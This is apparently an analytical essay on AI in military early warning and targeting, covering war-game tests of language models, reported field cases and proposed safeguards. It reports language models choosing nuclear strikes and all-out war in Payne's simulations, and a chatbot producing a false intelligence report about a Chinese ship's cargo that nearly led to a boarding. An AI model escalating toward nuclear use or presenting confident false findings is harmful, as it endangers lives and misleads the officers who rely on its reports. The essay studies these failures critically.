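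The figure for strikes may be too high, however. Payne counted every action numbered 450 or higher as tactical use, but two of those actions, at 850 and 950, are threats to destroy cities, so a game could count without anyone using a nuclear weapon. His appendix mentions three times when a side made such a threat before either side had used one. Of the 21 games, both sides signalled in 20, and at least one side used a nuclear weapon in 17 to 20. The lower figure assumes that the three threats came from separate games with no later strike.

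The numbers are lower for each model than for each game, because it took only one side to cross a threshold.

| Share of its games in which the model reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| "Tactical use" or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| A threat against cities or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

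Computer Weekly gives GPT-5.2 a rate of 79% for tactical strikes, but that is Gemini's figure. The bottom row includes accidental escalation. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident escalated a lesser action it had chosen, while Gemini chose all-out war once. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, and Payne does not say how many of the crossings of lower thresholds were accidental.

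### The effect of deadlines

Nine games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn limit. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and if neither side had won outright by then, whoever held more territory won. GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with deadlines. Its median highest action per game was 175 without a deadline, which means moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, and 900 with one, which falls between the two threats against cities. It crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with deadlines. Leaving out its game against itself, it lost all four open-ended games and won six of the eight with deadlines. Claude's highest actions barely changed, but it won six of six open-ended games and only two of six with deadlines.

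The scenarios' stories could also explain the models' behavior. Payne acknowledges that each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time from the effect of the story. In one of the scenarios with a deadline, the models received instructions that an enemy nuclear strike was imminent and that success "requires decisive nuclear action". In another, defeat meant the destruction of the government. No scenario without a deadline was as extreme as these two.

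The deadline still seems to have mattered. In one deadline scenario, GPT-5.2 reached between 450 and 725 even though the dispute was only over mineral deposits, compared with 125 to 450 in the open-ended games. Payne also mentions, without giving figures, that GPT-5.2 tended to de-escalate in earlier runs of the imminent-strike scenario in which he did not enforce the deadline. A proper test would run the same scenario many times with and without a deadline.

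The practical problem with using a model as an adviser is distribution shift, meaning that the conditions it faces in use differ from those it was tested in. Someone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in crises without a deadline would have judged it cautious, perhaps too cautious. Those tests would not have covered the conditions of a real attack warning, which leaves only minutes to respond.

The models' forecasts of each other failed in a similar way to the "no change" baselines. In one game, GPT-5.2 mostly acted with restraint for 18 turns and often did less than it had signalled. On turn 19, Gemini cited this record and forecast a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead chose a series of tactical nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into all-out war. Past restraint had been a good proxy for future restraint until the deadline approached. Across the tournament, between 51% and 66% of each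 model's forecasts were close to the opponent's actual move, but these averages don't show whether a model was wrong on the turn that decided a game.

The models also treated their opponents' accidental escalations as deliberate aggression. Payne prompted them to consider telling opponents when an escalation was unintended, but none did so explicitly.

### How far the games reflect advice in a crisis

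The rules of the game rewarded escalation, so a player who held back against an aggressive opponent would usually lose. On each turn, the side that chose the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points won outright. A threat against cities had little effect on territory until one side had used a nuclear weapon. The models' input left out these formulas but included the change in territory after every earlier turn.

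This makes it less surprising that none of the models in Payne's games ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest thing they did was return their forces to where they started. In several scenarios, the models were also told that they would lose their allies or invite new challenges if they backed down. Human players with the same instructions and scoring might have refused to concede too. Payne had no human players, so the games cannot show that the models were more willing to use nuclear weapons than people would have been.

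The win rate is a dangerous proxy because the game's rules reward willingness to escalate. A defence ministry that chose its adviser by win rate would in effect be selecting for that willingness. The models' escalation in these tests is not itself a Goodhart-style failure, since nobody trained them on the game.

Payne accepts that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all his findings, and he expected newer versions to replace the three models soon. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that he ran every game in English and examines whether prompts in another language, such as Japanese, make models more restrained. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends the testing to arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

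These results don't show what would happen if a model advised a person. Payne's models acted directly, and he notes that nobody proposes to let them make nuclear decisions. An officer might reject a recommendation to strike, or accept it because time was short. The effect of bad advice depends on automation bias and algorithm aversion as well as the model.

### The event missing from every test

The VIEWS training data start in 1990 and contain no nuclear attack, so a program that always answered "no nuclear attack" would be 100% accurate on them. A different performance measure would not help, because data without attacks cannot be used to estimate what share of attacks a system would detect. Developers can test parts of a warning system on real events, such as missile launches, but they have to extrapolate from those results to an attack. The extremal variant of Goodhart's law concerns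 this kind of extrapolation, to conditions in which nobody has checked the proxy.

A simulated crisis can include a nuclear attack, but its designer decides what leads to one and what it achieves. Payne hopes to calibrate such simulations against known patterns of human reasoning. No such pattern exists for the most important decision, whether to launch a nuclear strike on another nuclear power, because no leader has ever ordered one. He also suggests that the human taboo against nuclear use may be weaker than it looks, since every crisis between nuclear powers so far has ended without anyone breaking it. If he is right, the historical record may be as poor a guide to leaders' behavior in a worse crisis as it is to a model's.

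## What is reported of AI tools in military use

Armed forces already use language models and other machine learning in their intelligence work. Most of what outsiders know comes from journalists' unnamed sources and from people who worked on the systems, so it is weaker evidence than an official inquiry or an experiment. Several of the best-reported cases concern targeting rather than warning, but they are relevant because a targeting system also has to infer from indirect signs whether something is hostile.

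### How far AI has entered warning by late 2026

The United States openly promotes the general use of AI across its armed forces. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, released a strategy for giving leading AI models to three million military and civilian staff "at all classification levels", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. The department also has its own AI platform, GenAI.mil, which more than 1.3 million people used within five months, according to a department figure in TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*. The figure doesn't measure how often the platform's answers were right.

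Hegseth said the military was using "every tool of AI" in its 2026 war with Iran, according to The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*. Most of the details come from press reports. Anthropic's language model Claude was part of Palantir's Maven Smart System and suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. President Trump had announced hours earlier that the government would stop using Anthropic's tools, according to The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026). Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* lists agreements that Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon have since signed with the Pentagon, and a reported deal for the Grok model.

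Governments disclose much less about nuclear warning. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI would help his staff sort information faster but must not make nuclear decisions. Northrop Grumman was developing its missile-tracking program for the Space Force that year, but it is unclear whether warning crews now rely on it. Russia and China disclose even less. Analysts infer that both will use machine learning on sensor data, because both do research on it and China is building up its early-warning system, partly with Russian help. That is a reasonable guess, but it isn't evidence that any particular system is in service.

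AI could also affect nuclear warning without being installed in a warning centre. If NORAD can still count strategic intelligence as one of the two positive signs it needs for high confidence, as Blair described, that sign could come from an analyst's chatbot. The officers weighing the evidence would see an intelligence report and might not know that the report's conclusion came from a chatbot.

### Raven Sentry in Afghanistan

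The most favourable account of AI in warning concerns Raven Sentry, a program that American intelligence officers in Afghanistan used to forecast insurgent attacks. Colonel Thomas Spahr, who had served on the intelligence staff in Kabul, described it in 2024 in the US Army War College's journal *Parameters*. The coalition was withdrawing troops and losing the information sources that came with them, so the officers turned to unclassified data. Raven Sentry used records of past attacks, news reports, social media, commercial satellite images, the weather and the calendar. It looked for conditions that had preceded earlier attacks, such as mild temperatures, dark nights and activity around places where insurgents had gathered before.

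Spahr reported that by October 2020 the program was about 70% accurate, similar to human analysts, and much faster than they were. *The Economist* explained that when the program gave an attack its highest probability, 80% to 90%, an attack followed about 70% of the time. The program was therefore somewhat overconfident, but an officer who knew the real figure could easily have corrected for it.

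The 70% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often attacks happened overall. Suppose each forecast covered one town for 12 days. If that town was attacked in 60% of 12-day periods, a forecast that came true 70% of the time would have had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6. If it was attacked in 5% of them, the ratio would have been about 44, and the program would have been very useful. The figure also leaves out the attacks that Raven Sentry missed.

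Warnings could also have changed the outcome. If a garrison reinforced its checkpoints after a warning and the insurgents called off the attack, a correct forecast would count as a false alarm. This effect, the causal variant of Goodhart's law, would make the program look worse than it was.

Spahr was a well-informed insider, but the military's own team made the measurement, and no independent evaluation has appeared. Raven Sentry shut down when the coalition left in 2021, so the Taliban had little time to learn how to mislead it. Spahr expected future enemies to try to trick such systems and corrupt their data. He describes no serious error, so there is nothing to classify under the three-way test.

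Unlike the developers of any nuclear warning system, Raven Sentry's developers had plenty of examples to learn from and a quick way to check each forecast, because Afghanistan had suffered thousands of attacks.

### The SIM cards of October 2023

On the night before Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, its fighters in Gaza put Israeli SIM cards into their phones, and Israeli intelligence noticed. The cards would let the phones work on Israeli networks if the fighters crossed the border. In February 2024, a television channel reported that fighters had activated about 1,000 cards. The army and the Shin Bet security service called that number false and said that there had been only dozens, and that fighters had activated cards in the same way before.

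No attack had followed those earlier activations, so the signal had come to look like part of an exercise. *The New York Times* reported in October 2023 that Ronen Bar, the Shin Bet's chief, went to headquarters during the night and thought at first that Hamas was probably holding another drill. The service sent a small counter-terrorism team south as a precaution. Senior officers discussed this and other signs before dawn, but they did not expect an immediate attack.

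The officers' reading of the signal was reasonable. Suppose Hamas activated the cards for three exercises a year and would launch a real invasion once in 20 years. The cards would then be activated before 60 exercises and one invasion, so the chance of an attack on any night they were activated would be only about 1.6%. The mistake was to respond as if the chance were zero. By the threshold formula, a 1.6% chance justifies reinforcing the border if being caught unprepared is more than 60 times as bad as reinforcing it unnecessarily for a night, and it clearly was. Israel's leaders had also underestimated the chance of an invasion from the start. Its intelligence services had obtained a Hamas invasion plan more than a year earlier and judged it beyond the group's abilities.

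Under the three-way test, this was an ordinary proxy error, specifically a false negative. It would be an adversarial Goodhart failure if Hamas had activated the SIM cards on earlier nights to get Israel used to them, but there is no good public evidence that this was its purpose. AI does not seem to have caused the misreading, although critics have blamed Israel's broader faith in sensors and cameras. An AI system could easily have made the same mistake, because a model trained on the earlier nights, when activated SIM cards had always meant an exercise, would have learned to interpret them that way.

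### Lavender and the scoring of suspects

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation of Lavender, an Israeli system, in *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. He relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of being a militant, and that early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people.

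Lavender reportedly learned from the records of known militants and then looked for people with similar features, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or frequently changing phone or address. Such features are weak proxies in a war, because people who flee bombing change address often and may borrow or replace a phone. According to Abraham's sources, the system also picked out police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives and people who shared a militant's name.

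The army reportedly approved the system for wide use after staff checked a sample of several hundred people by hand and found the system right about 90% of the time. A random sample of that size would give a fairly precise figure, but it could still be wrong if the checkers, who had only other intelligence to go on, misjudged who was a militant. The figure also applies only to the threshold used in the test, and Abraham's sources said the army kept changing that threshold. If commanders lowered it to get more targets, the error rate among the added names was probably higher.

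Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was male. At that speed, one officer could have checked all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. With a 10% error rate, about 3,700 of those names would have been wrong. The army did not strike everyone on the list, so this figure is not an estimate of wrongful deaths.

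The Israeli military denied the central claim, saying that it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for comparing sources of intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The two sides could partly be describing the same software in different words, since a database that ranks people by their similarity to known militants is also a classifier. But they contradict each other on how carefully people checked its output, and nobody outside the military has been able to inspect the records.

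Abraham's sources describe a classifier that marked people as militants, but by the military's account no such classifier existed. If the sources are right, marking a civilian as a militant because of a borrowed phone is an ordinary proxy error. One source also said that the training examples included employees of Gaza's internal security ministry whom he did not consider militants. Developers would then have optimised the system to find people connected to Hamas's government, and any resulting strikes on civil servants would be Goodhart-style failures. Errors caused by pressure to produce targets would be too, if commanders measured success by the number of names.

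### The Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) describes a false alarm during the war with Iran in spring 2026. A chatbot produced a false claim that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The claim circulated through the US military in an intelligence report, and the military made plans to intercept the ship.

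The error began with the ship's cargo manifest. US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, had produced intelligence about it, which an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot to assess. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and wrongly identified the cargo. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports instead that the analyst combined the two kinds of source and gave them to the chatbot. The difference matters for blame, because a chatbot choosing the intercepts may have picked whatever fitted a nuclear explanation, whereas an analyst choosing them may already have suspected nuclear cargo.

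The analyst then used AI again, this time to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Officials treated it as regular intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. Armed personnel got ready to board the ship, and military aircraft took off. Officials did not look at the intelligence more closely until shortly before the operation was due to start. They then discovered how the analyst had produced it and called off the boarding.

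CNN's sources support some parts of this story better than others. The counts below come mainly from Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, which retells CNN's account in detail.

| Claim | Support reported by CNN |
|---|---|
| The military moved to intercept the ship | Four sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two sources |
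| Aircraft were already in the air | Two sources |
| The intelligence report was "entirely false" | One source |
| Similar AI errors have occurred elsewhere in US intelligence | One source |
| What the ship was really carrying | CNN could not find out |
| Whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product | CNN could not find out |

### Why the format hid the chatbot

A standard intelligence report looks much the same whoever writes it, which helps busy readers but removes clues about its origin. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* points out that military decision-makers are used to treating such documents as reliable. In effect, they use the format as a proxy for the work that normally goes into it, in which a trained person compares the sources and decides how far to rely on each. That was sensible when a trained person needed time to produce such a report,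 but a language model can produce one in seconds from any claim.

If the analyst had forwarded the chatbot's original answer, a reader would probably have asked where the claim came from. The second use of AI removed the cue to ask. It might also have removed any hedges in the first answer, since condensing a text into a formal finding can easily drop a word like "possibly", but the chatbot's wording is not public. The KGB's London office did something similar without AI in 1984, when it sent a newspaper story to Moscow as a top-priority cable without naming the newspaper.

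The mixture of sources may also have made the claim look stronger than it was, because a finding that draws on both public records and secret intercepts seems to have two independent supports. If neither source mentioned nuclear parts and the chatbot inferred them from the combination, the claim rested only on that inference. The duty officers at NORAD in June 1980 could check the warning display against the sensors. The readers of this report could make a similar check only by going back to the manifest and the intercepts, and they found the error when they did.

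The war made the claim easier to believe. The United States was fighting Iran over nuclear weapons, so officers feared finding parts for a nuclear programme on a ship in the region. The crew of the Vincennes had also been expecting an attack when they misidentified an airliner. Unlike that crew, the officials had time to check, and their first steps were reversible because pilots can turn back, whereas a boarding cannot be undone.

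It is unclear how close this came to war. One of CNN's sources said that the report "almost started a war", but that is a judgement about what China would have done. In a similar case in 1993, the United States accused a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. After weeks of confrontation, China agreed to an inspection in Saudi Arabia, which found none. The affair humiliated China and caused lasting resentment, but it did not lead to fighting. An armed boarding without consent during a war would have been more dangerous. The *Yinhe* case also shows that intelligence services can be wrong about a Chinese ship's cargo without using AI.

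Under the three-way test, the chatbot's misidentification was at least an ordinary proxy error, because the chatbot took some feature of the records as a sign of nuclear parts. Sending the report out without an adequate check was a fault in handling the data. The misidentification could also be a Goodhart-style failure if the chatbot's developers trained it on scores that reward confident guesses, as Kalai and co-authors argue is common, or if the analyst's superiors rewarded speed. Some intelligence officials told CNN that AI was putting analysts under pressure to produce and share information faster, according to The Indian Express. But the Goodhart explanation remains unproven, because nobody has shown that either pressure caused this error, and it is not known which chatbot the analyst used or what the question was.

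### The school in Minab

In late February 2026 an American missile strike hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed an estimated 120 children. Because the US military was reportedly using AI to select targets on a large scale, many people suspected that AI had chosen the school. The published findings mostly concern older and simpler failures.

The United States had once classified the building as part of an Iranian naval facility. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. According to a *Los Angeles Times* report summarised by The Decoder, that tool had no link to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its entry. The satellite imagery was reportedly seven years old, about the same age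 as the note.

The official database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement is years late, and Congress's auditors reported problems with the system in 2020. Military staff can also check whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate, an optional step called target vetting, but it is unclear whether anyone did this for the school. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the original Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

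The missing link between the databases was a fault in the system. The strike also involved an ordinary proxy error, because the old entry was a poor proxy for what the building had become. Neither problem required AI, since a human planner working from the same database could have picked the same building. The published account does not establish that the Maven system, or Claude within it, recommended the school.

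AI may still have contributed by increasing the pace. A thousand targets in one day averages one every 86 seconds. If a careful check took ten minutes, a thousand checks would need about 167 hours of staff time. These figures are weak evidence on their own, because Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had reviewed targets before the war began and many people could have shared the work. To show that AI was to blame, investigators would need evidence that the pace caused someone to skip a check that would have found the school.

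### Better warning or false confidence

Supporters of these tools can reasonably point out that people missed the analyst's note for seven years. Intelligence services collect far more than their staff can read, and software can keep comparing databases without fatigue. Some targeting experts told the *Los Angeles Times* that an automatic comparison with a public service such as Google Maps could have flagged a building like the school for a person to examine. Raven Sentry offers some support for the broader claim that software can help analysts, since it apparently matched their performance while the coalition was losing its usual sources.

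Critics answer that a faster tool can make an organisation more confident without making it better informed. Several of CNN's sources said that younger analysts were more likely to trust AI without enough scrutiny, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*. This fits the experiments in which people accepted an aid's wrong answers, though it could also reflect older colleagues' prejudice. Officials also told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools and have no single standard for checking the output.

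The number of errors that reach readers depends largely on how analysts use the time AI saves them. Suppose an analyst writes five reports a week and 2% of them contain a serious error, which is one bad report every ten weeks. If the analyst writes 25 reports a week with AI at the same error rate, there is a bad one every two weeks. Readers then have five times as many errors to catch and no more time to catch them. If the analyst instead wrote the same five reports and used the spare hours to check sources, the error rate would probably fall. CNN's account of pressure for speed suggests that at least some offices are using the time to produce more reports.

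The benefits are also likely to be greatest where mistakes show up quickly. The Raven Sentry team learned within days whether a forecast was right and could adjust the program. When an automatic comparison of maps raises a question, a person can settle it by checking a recent photograph. But a claim about an opponent's nuclear intentions may go untested for years, so a tool that rates a wrong claim as highly certain could keep its good reputation until a crisis.

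### How far to trust these accounts

At least nine other outlets repeated the CNN story, which can make it seem better confirmed than it is. They all relied on CNN's report and added little or no reporting of their own. Some details also changed in the retelling. TechRadar's headline puts nuclear arms on board instead of components, and Engadget describes a near-attack where CNN's sources described a planned boarding. Ynetnews attributes the boarding preparations and the airborne aircraft to four sources, although CNN had only two for each.

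CNN's four sources may not be independent either, since they could all have heard about the episode from the same briefing. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, but that does not confirm the account, because armed forces often decline to discuss intelligence whether a story is true or false. The basic sequence is probably right, because the account is specific and comes from reporters who cover intelligence, but the claim that it nearly led to war is much less certain.

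Insiders have their own reasons to speak. An officer who disliked Hegseth's strategy would be keen to tell a reporter about its failures, and one who helped build Raven Sentry would naturally remember its successes. Abraham's sources may have wanted to expose a practice they found wrong, while the Israeli military had an interest in denying it. These motives affect which cases become public, but they don't show that anyone lied.

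The larger gap is the unknown number of cases that never reach a reporter. If two of 100,000 AI-assisted reports sent out by American analysts were badly wrong, the tools may be more reliable than the people they help, but if it was two of 200, the tools are dangerous. The CNN source who said such errors had happened elsewhere gave no count. The Pentagon has published how many people use its chatbots, but not how many of those users' reports it later had to withdraw.

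## Engineering safeguards and the evidence for them

Engineers and researchers have proposed remedies for most of the failures described so far, but have tested few of them in controlled experiments on military tasks. Many of the remedies come from machine learning or from experiments on civilian decisions.

| Safeguard | Failure it targets | Military evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Two kinds of sensor | One sensor mistakes something harmless for a missile | Past alarms, but no controlled test |
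| Independently written software | One program contains a fault | An experiment with students' missile-defence programs |
| Combined indicators | One indicator is noisy or manipulated | Conflict forecasts, but not crisis warning |
| Held-back indicators | Developers or reporters select on the proxy | None, borrowed from machine learning |
| Calibration, conformal prediction and abstention | A classifier is confidently wrong | Raven Sentry's hit rate, otherwise borrowed |
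| Tests for rare events and deception | Ordinary testing misses a weakness | Routine in weapons testing, but with few published results |
| Raw evidence and counter-evidence on screen | People accept an alarm without checking it | Past alarms, but no controlled test |
| A person's judgement before the machine's | Automation bias | Aircraft recognition used this order but did not test it against another |

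### Confirmation by a different kind of sensor

Under dual phenomenology, a warning counts as confirmed only when satellite and radar evidence agree. Staff first assess the satellite's detection of heat, then separately assess whether a radar has detected an object on a matching path. A sunlit cloud can cause a false detection by an infrared satellite, but a radar will not track it as a missile.

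According to Hayes, Strategic Command's instruction grades each type of sensor by how much of the threat area it covers, with green for at least 75% and red for less than 25%. For shorter-range missiles, the top rating requires "stereo" coverage, in which two infrared satellites view the same plume from different angles. The second angle helps locate a missile and would reveal that some apparent plumes are reflections. But a burning pipeline is hot from every angle, so the second satellite would give the same false reading as the first.

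The instruction also guards against a simpler kind of false confirmation, in which one event is processed as two. Satellite reports reach the warning centre over a fast link and again over a slower one designed to survive an attack, so software deletes the second copy.

The evidence for dual phenomenology is historical. Comparing sensors helped officers dismiss false alarms at NORAD, but Petrov had to judge the 1983 alarm before Soviet radars could have confirmed it. The rule also can't screen out a harmless rocket, such as one used for research, because it is both hot and visible to radar. It works less well against cruise missiles and bombers, which give off much less heat than a ballistic missile.

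Software can undo the rule by merging the two assessments into one. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, assume that American warning systems will use AI to fuse data from several sensors, partly to reduce false positives. Fusion averages out noise and keeps working if one sensor fails, but a very strong reading from one sensor can outweigh the lack of a detection by another.

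Suppose the odds of an attack are about 1 to 1,000. An unusual reflection causes an infrared reading that the software treats as 100,000 times more likely during an attack than otherwise. The radar should have detected a missile by now but has not, which reduces the odds of an attack tenfold. Multiplying these gives odds of 10 to 1, so the screen shows a 91% chance of attack. Under dual phenomenology, the attack would be unconfirmed because the radar detected nothing.

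Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, think China may be taking this route. Researchers linked to its armed forces have published several designs that use machine learning to combine sensor readings into one verdict. Richter and Tom would take it as a good sign if China kept a separate assessment for each type of sensor or treated the fused verdict only as advice. They found little evidence of either. But they relied on open publications, and a technical paper on fusion does not show what a commander must see before a launch. They acknowledge that a confident judgement is hard to reach.

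### Whether separate software makes separate mistakes

Two sensors can also fail together if the same program processes their data. One remedy is to have several teams independently write versions of the program and use the output that most versions agree on. If the versions fail independently, two of them will very rarely be wrong about the same input.

Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently, using a missile-defence problem, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random test cases before the researchers ran it on a million more. Six versions never failed in the larger test, and 23 of the 27 were right more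 than 99.9% of the time.

Given their failure rates, two or more versions would have failed together on about 126 of the million cases if they had failed independently. They did so on 1,255, about ten times as many. In two cases, eight versions failed at once. Some of the shared mistakes came from similar misunderstandings of geometry. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when precision is limited. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson examined all involved versions from both universities, so separating the teams did not prevent them.

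The programs were short, no more than about 1,000 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson also counted an error in any of 241 results as a failure. Most of these results were intermediate steps, so not every failure would have changed the launch decision. A majority vote among several programs may still be more reliable than a single program, though by less than the assumption of independence predicts, and Knight and Leveson do not conclude that the method is useless.

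Machine learning adds another way for systems to make the same mistakes. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that models of different designs are likely to make correlated errors if developers train them on the same data, and that models adapted from the same base model may do so too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often errors matched across more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Errors matched more often among more accurate models, even when the models came from different companies.

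Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found something similar in forecasting. Three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered 568 questions about events such as elections and new technology, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro compares this with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, taken from other research. The measure probably exaggerates how much the models share a bias. It subtracts the outcome from each forecast, so forecasters who all miss the same surprise will have correlated errors even if they reasoned independently. For example, the errors of two forecasters who always answered 50% would have a correlation of 1.

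Neither study used military questions, but both give an intelligence service good reason not to treat three chatbots that agree about an intercepted message as three independent sources. A second model is also unreliable for checking the first if it shares the first one's errors. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one.

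### Combining indicators and holding some back

A single indicator is easy to misread or manipulate, so a warning service can combine several. Analysts estimate a likelihood ratio for each indicator and can multiply the ratios if the indicators are independent. Otherwise, analysts should group indicators that share a cause and count each group roughly once.

Suppose a full car park, lit windows and cancelled speeches are each five times as likely before an attack as at other times. If the three indicators are independent, multiplying their ratios gives 125, which raises a probability of 1 in 1,000 to about 11%. If a single emergency meeting causes all three, the combined ratio is about 5 and the probability rises to only 0.5%.

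Adding more indicators does not solve this. If the errors of n indicators have equal variance and every pair has a correlation of r, averaging the indicators leaves this fraction of the original error variance:

1/n + (1 − 1/n) × r

Averaging ten independent indicators leaves a tenth of the variance of a single indicator. If the indicators have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging ten leaves 55% of the variance and averaging a hundred leaves 50.5%, so the extra 90 add almost nothing. A crisis can raise the correlation, because one mutual alert can trigger many indicators at once.

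Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest combining proxies as a defence against Goodhart's law, but only as future work. The best related evidence comes from a VIEWS competition, where combining the entries gave better forecasts than the average single model. Those forecasts were of the number of deaths in wars, and nobody was trying to manipulate them.

An intelligence service can guard against selection on a proxy by setting aside a few indicators before tuning begins. Developers may not use these indicators, and field officers do not know about them. The service tunes the system on the remaining indicators, then checks whether they still move with the ones it set aside. Suppose headquarters starts to reward reports of lit windows at a foreign ministry, and the reports triple. If the ministry's electricity use, which headquarters secretly tracks, has not changed, the rise in reports probably reflects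 the reward.

Holding back some indicators to check a warning system is an idea from machine learning, where developers keep test data out of training. No published trial has applied it to military warning indicators. By holding indicators back, the service gives up evidence that could have improved the warning. The check also becomes less reliable if developers revise the system every time its output conflicts with the held-back indicators, because they are then tuning it to those indicators too. And a held-back indicator that shares a cause with the others will match them even when all of them are misleading.

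### Confidence, unfamiliar inputs and the option to abstain

An overconfident classifier is easy to correct if its record is known, as Raven Sentry's was. Developers compare its confidence scores with its results on data held out of training, then adjust the scores. The correction may stop working when conditions change. Ovadia and colleagues found in 2019 that image classifiers recalibrated on ordinary pictures became badly overconfident as the pictures grew more distorted.

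Conformal prediction, a more formal method, gives a set of labels instead of just one. The set should contain the right label at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Suppose a classifier sorts radar tracks into airliner, fighter and missile, and its developers have 99 past tracks with known identities that they did not use in training.

1. For each of the 99 tracks, they take the probability that the classifier gave to the true label and subtract it from 1. A high result means a bad mistake.
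2. They sort the 99 results from lowest to highest and take the 90th. Suppose it is 0.75.
3. For a new track, they keep every label whose probability is at least 1 − 0.75, or 25%.

If a new track scores 92% airliner, 6% fighter and 2% missile, the set contains only "airliner". If it scores 48%, 45% and 7%, the set is "airliner or fighter", and the software does not choose between them. An officer then knows that the crew needs more evidence.

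The 90% rate holds because, if the new track comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its result is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has at least a 90% chance of falling within the first 90. This is true even for a bad classifier, but its sets will be large and unhelpful.

The argument assumes that the tracks are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the old and new ones together would make no difference. A crisis breaks this assumption. If the 99 tracks come from peacetime and fighters now fly along airliner routes, the classifier may score a fighter as 97% airliner. The set will then contain only "airliner", and the 90% rate no longer holds.

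Even in peacetime, the 90% rate is an average over all tracks. If 95 of every 100 tracks are airliners, a system could classify every airliner correctly, miss every fighter and missile, and still be right 95% of the time. Developers can apply the method to each category separately, but they then need enough examples of each. A 90% rate for missiles requires at least 9 known missile tracks, and a 99% rate requires at least 99. Missile tests can supply these, but no one has 99 examples of a nuclear attack, so the method cannot provide a 99% rate for detecting one.

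A system can also check whether an input resembles its training data. A simple range check would have flagged the burning refinery in the earlier example, because it was far brighter than any flash in the training data. Complicated data such as images are harder to check. Nalisnick and colleagues showed in 2019 that some models trained to rate how typical a picture was gave higher ratings to photographs of house numbers than to the photographs of animals and vehicles they were trained on.

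A real attack might also look unfamiliar, since the system would never have encountered one, so abstention is safe only if the software passes the case to a person instead of treating it as harmless. Passing cases on could overload the crew. Suppose a system tracks 300 objects an hour and abstains on 2% of them in peacetime, so the crew has 6 an hour to examine. If it abstains on 40% in a crisis, the crew has 120 an hour to examine and may start to guess.

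### Testing for rare events and deception

Ordinary testing can easily miss a rare fault. One of Knight and Leveson's programs had a fault that caused 607 failures in a million cases. A program that fails that rarely has about an 89% chance of passing 200 random tests, and this one passed.

Showing that a warning system is extremely reliable takes a very large number of tests. To show with 95% confidence that its false-alarm rate is below 1 in a million, engineers must observe about 3 million attack-free time windows without a false alarm. If each window lasts a minute, that takes nearly six years, and the count restarts whenever engineers make a significant change to the software. To show at the same confidence level that the system detects at least 99% of attacks, it would have to detect 299 in a row. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*,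 by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, concludes that statistical testing cannot establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. It also concludes that experiments cannot justify assuming that separately written versions of the software fail independently at that level of reliability.

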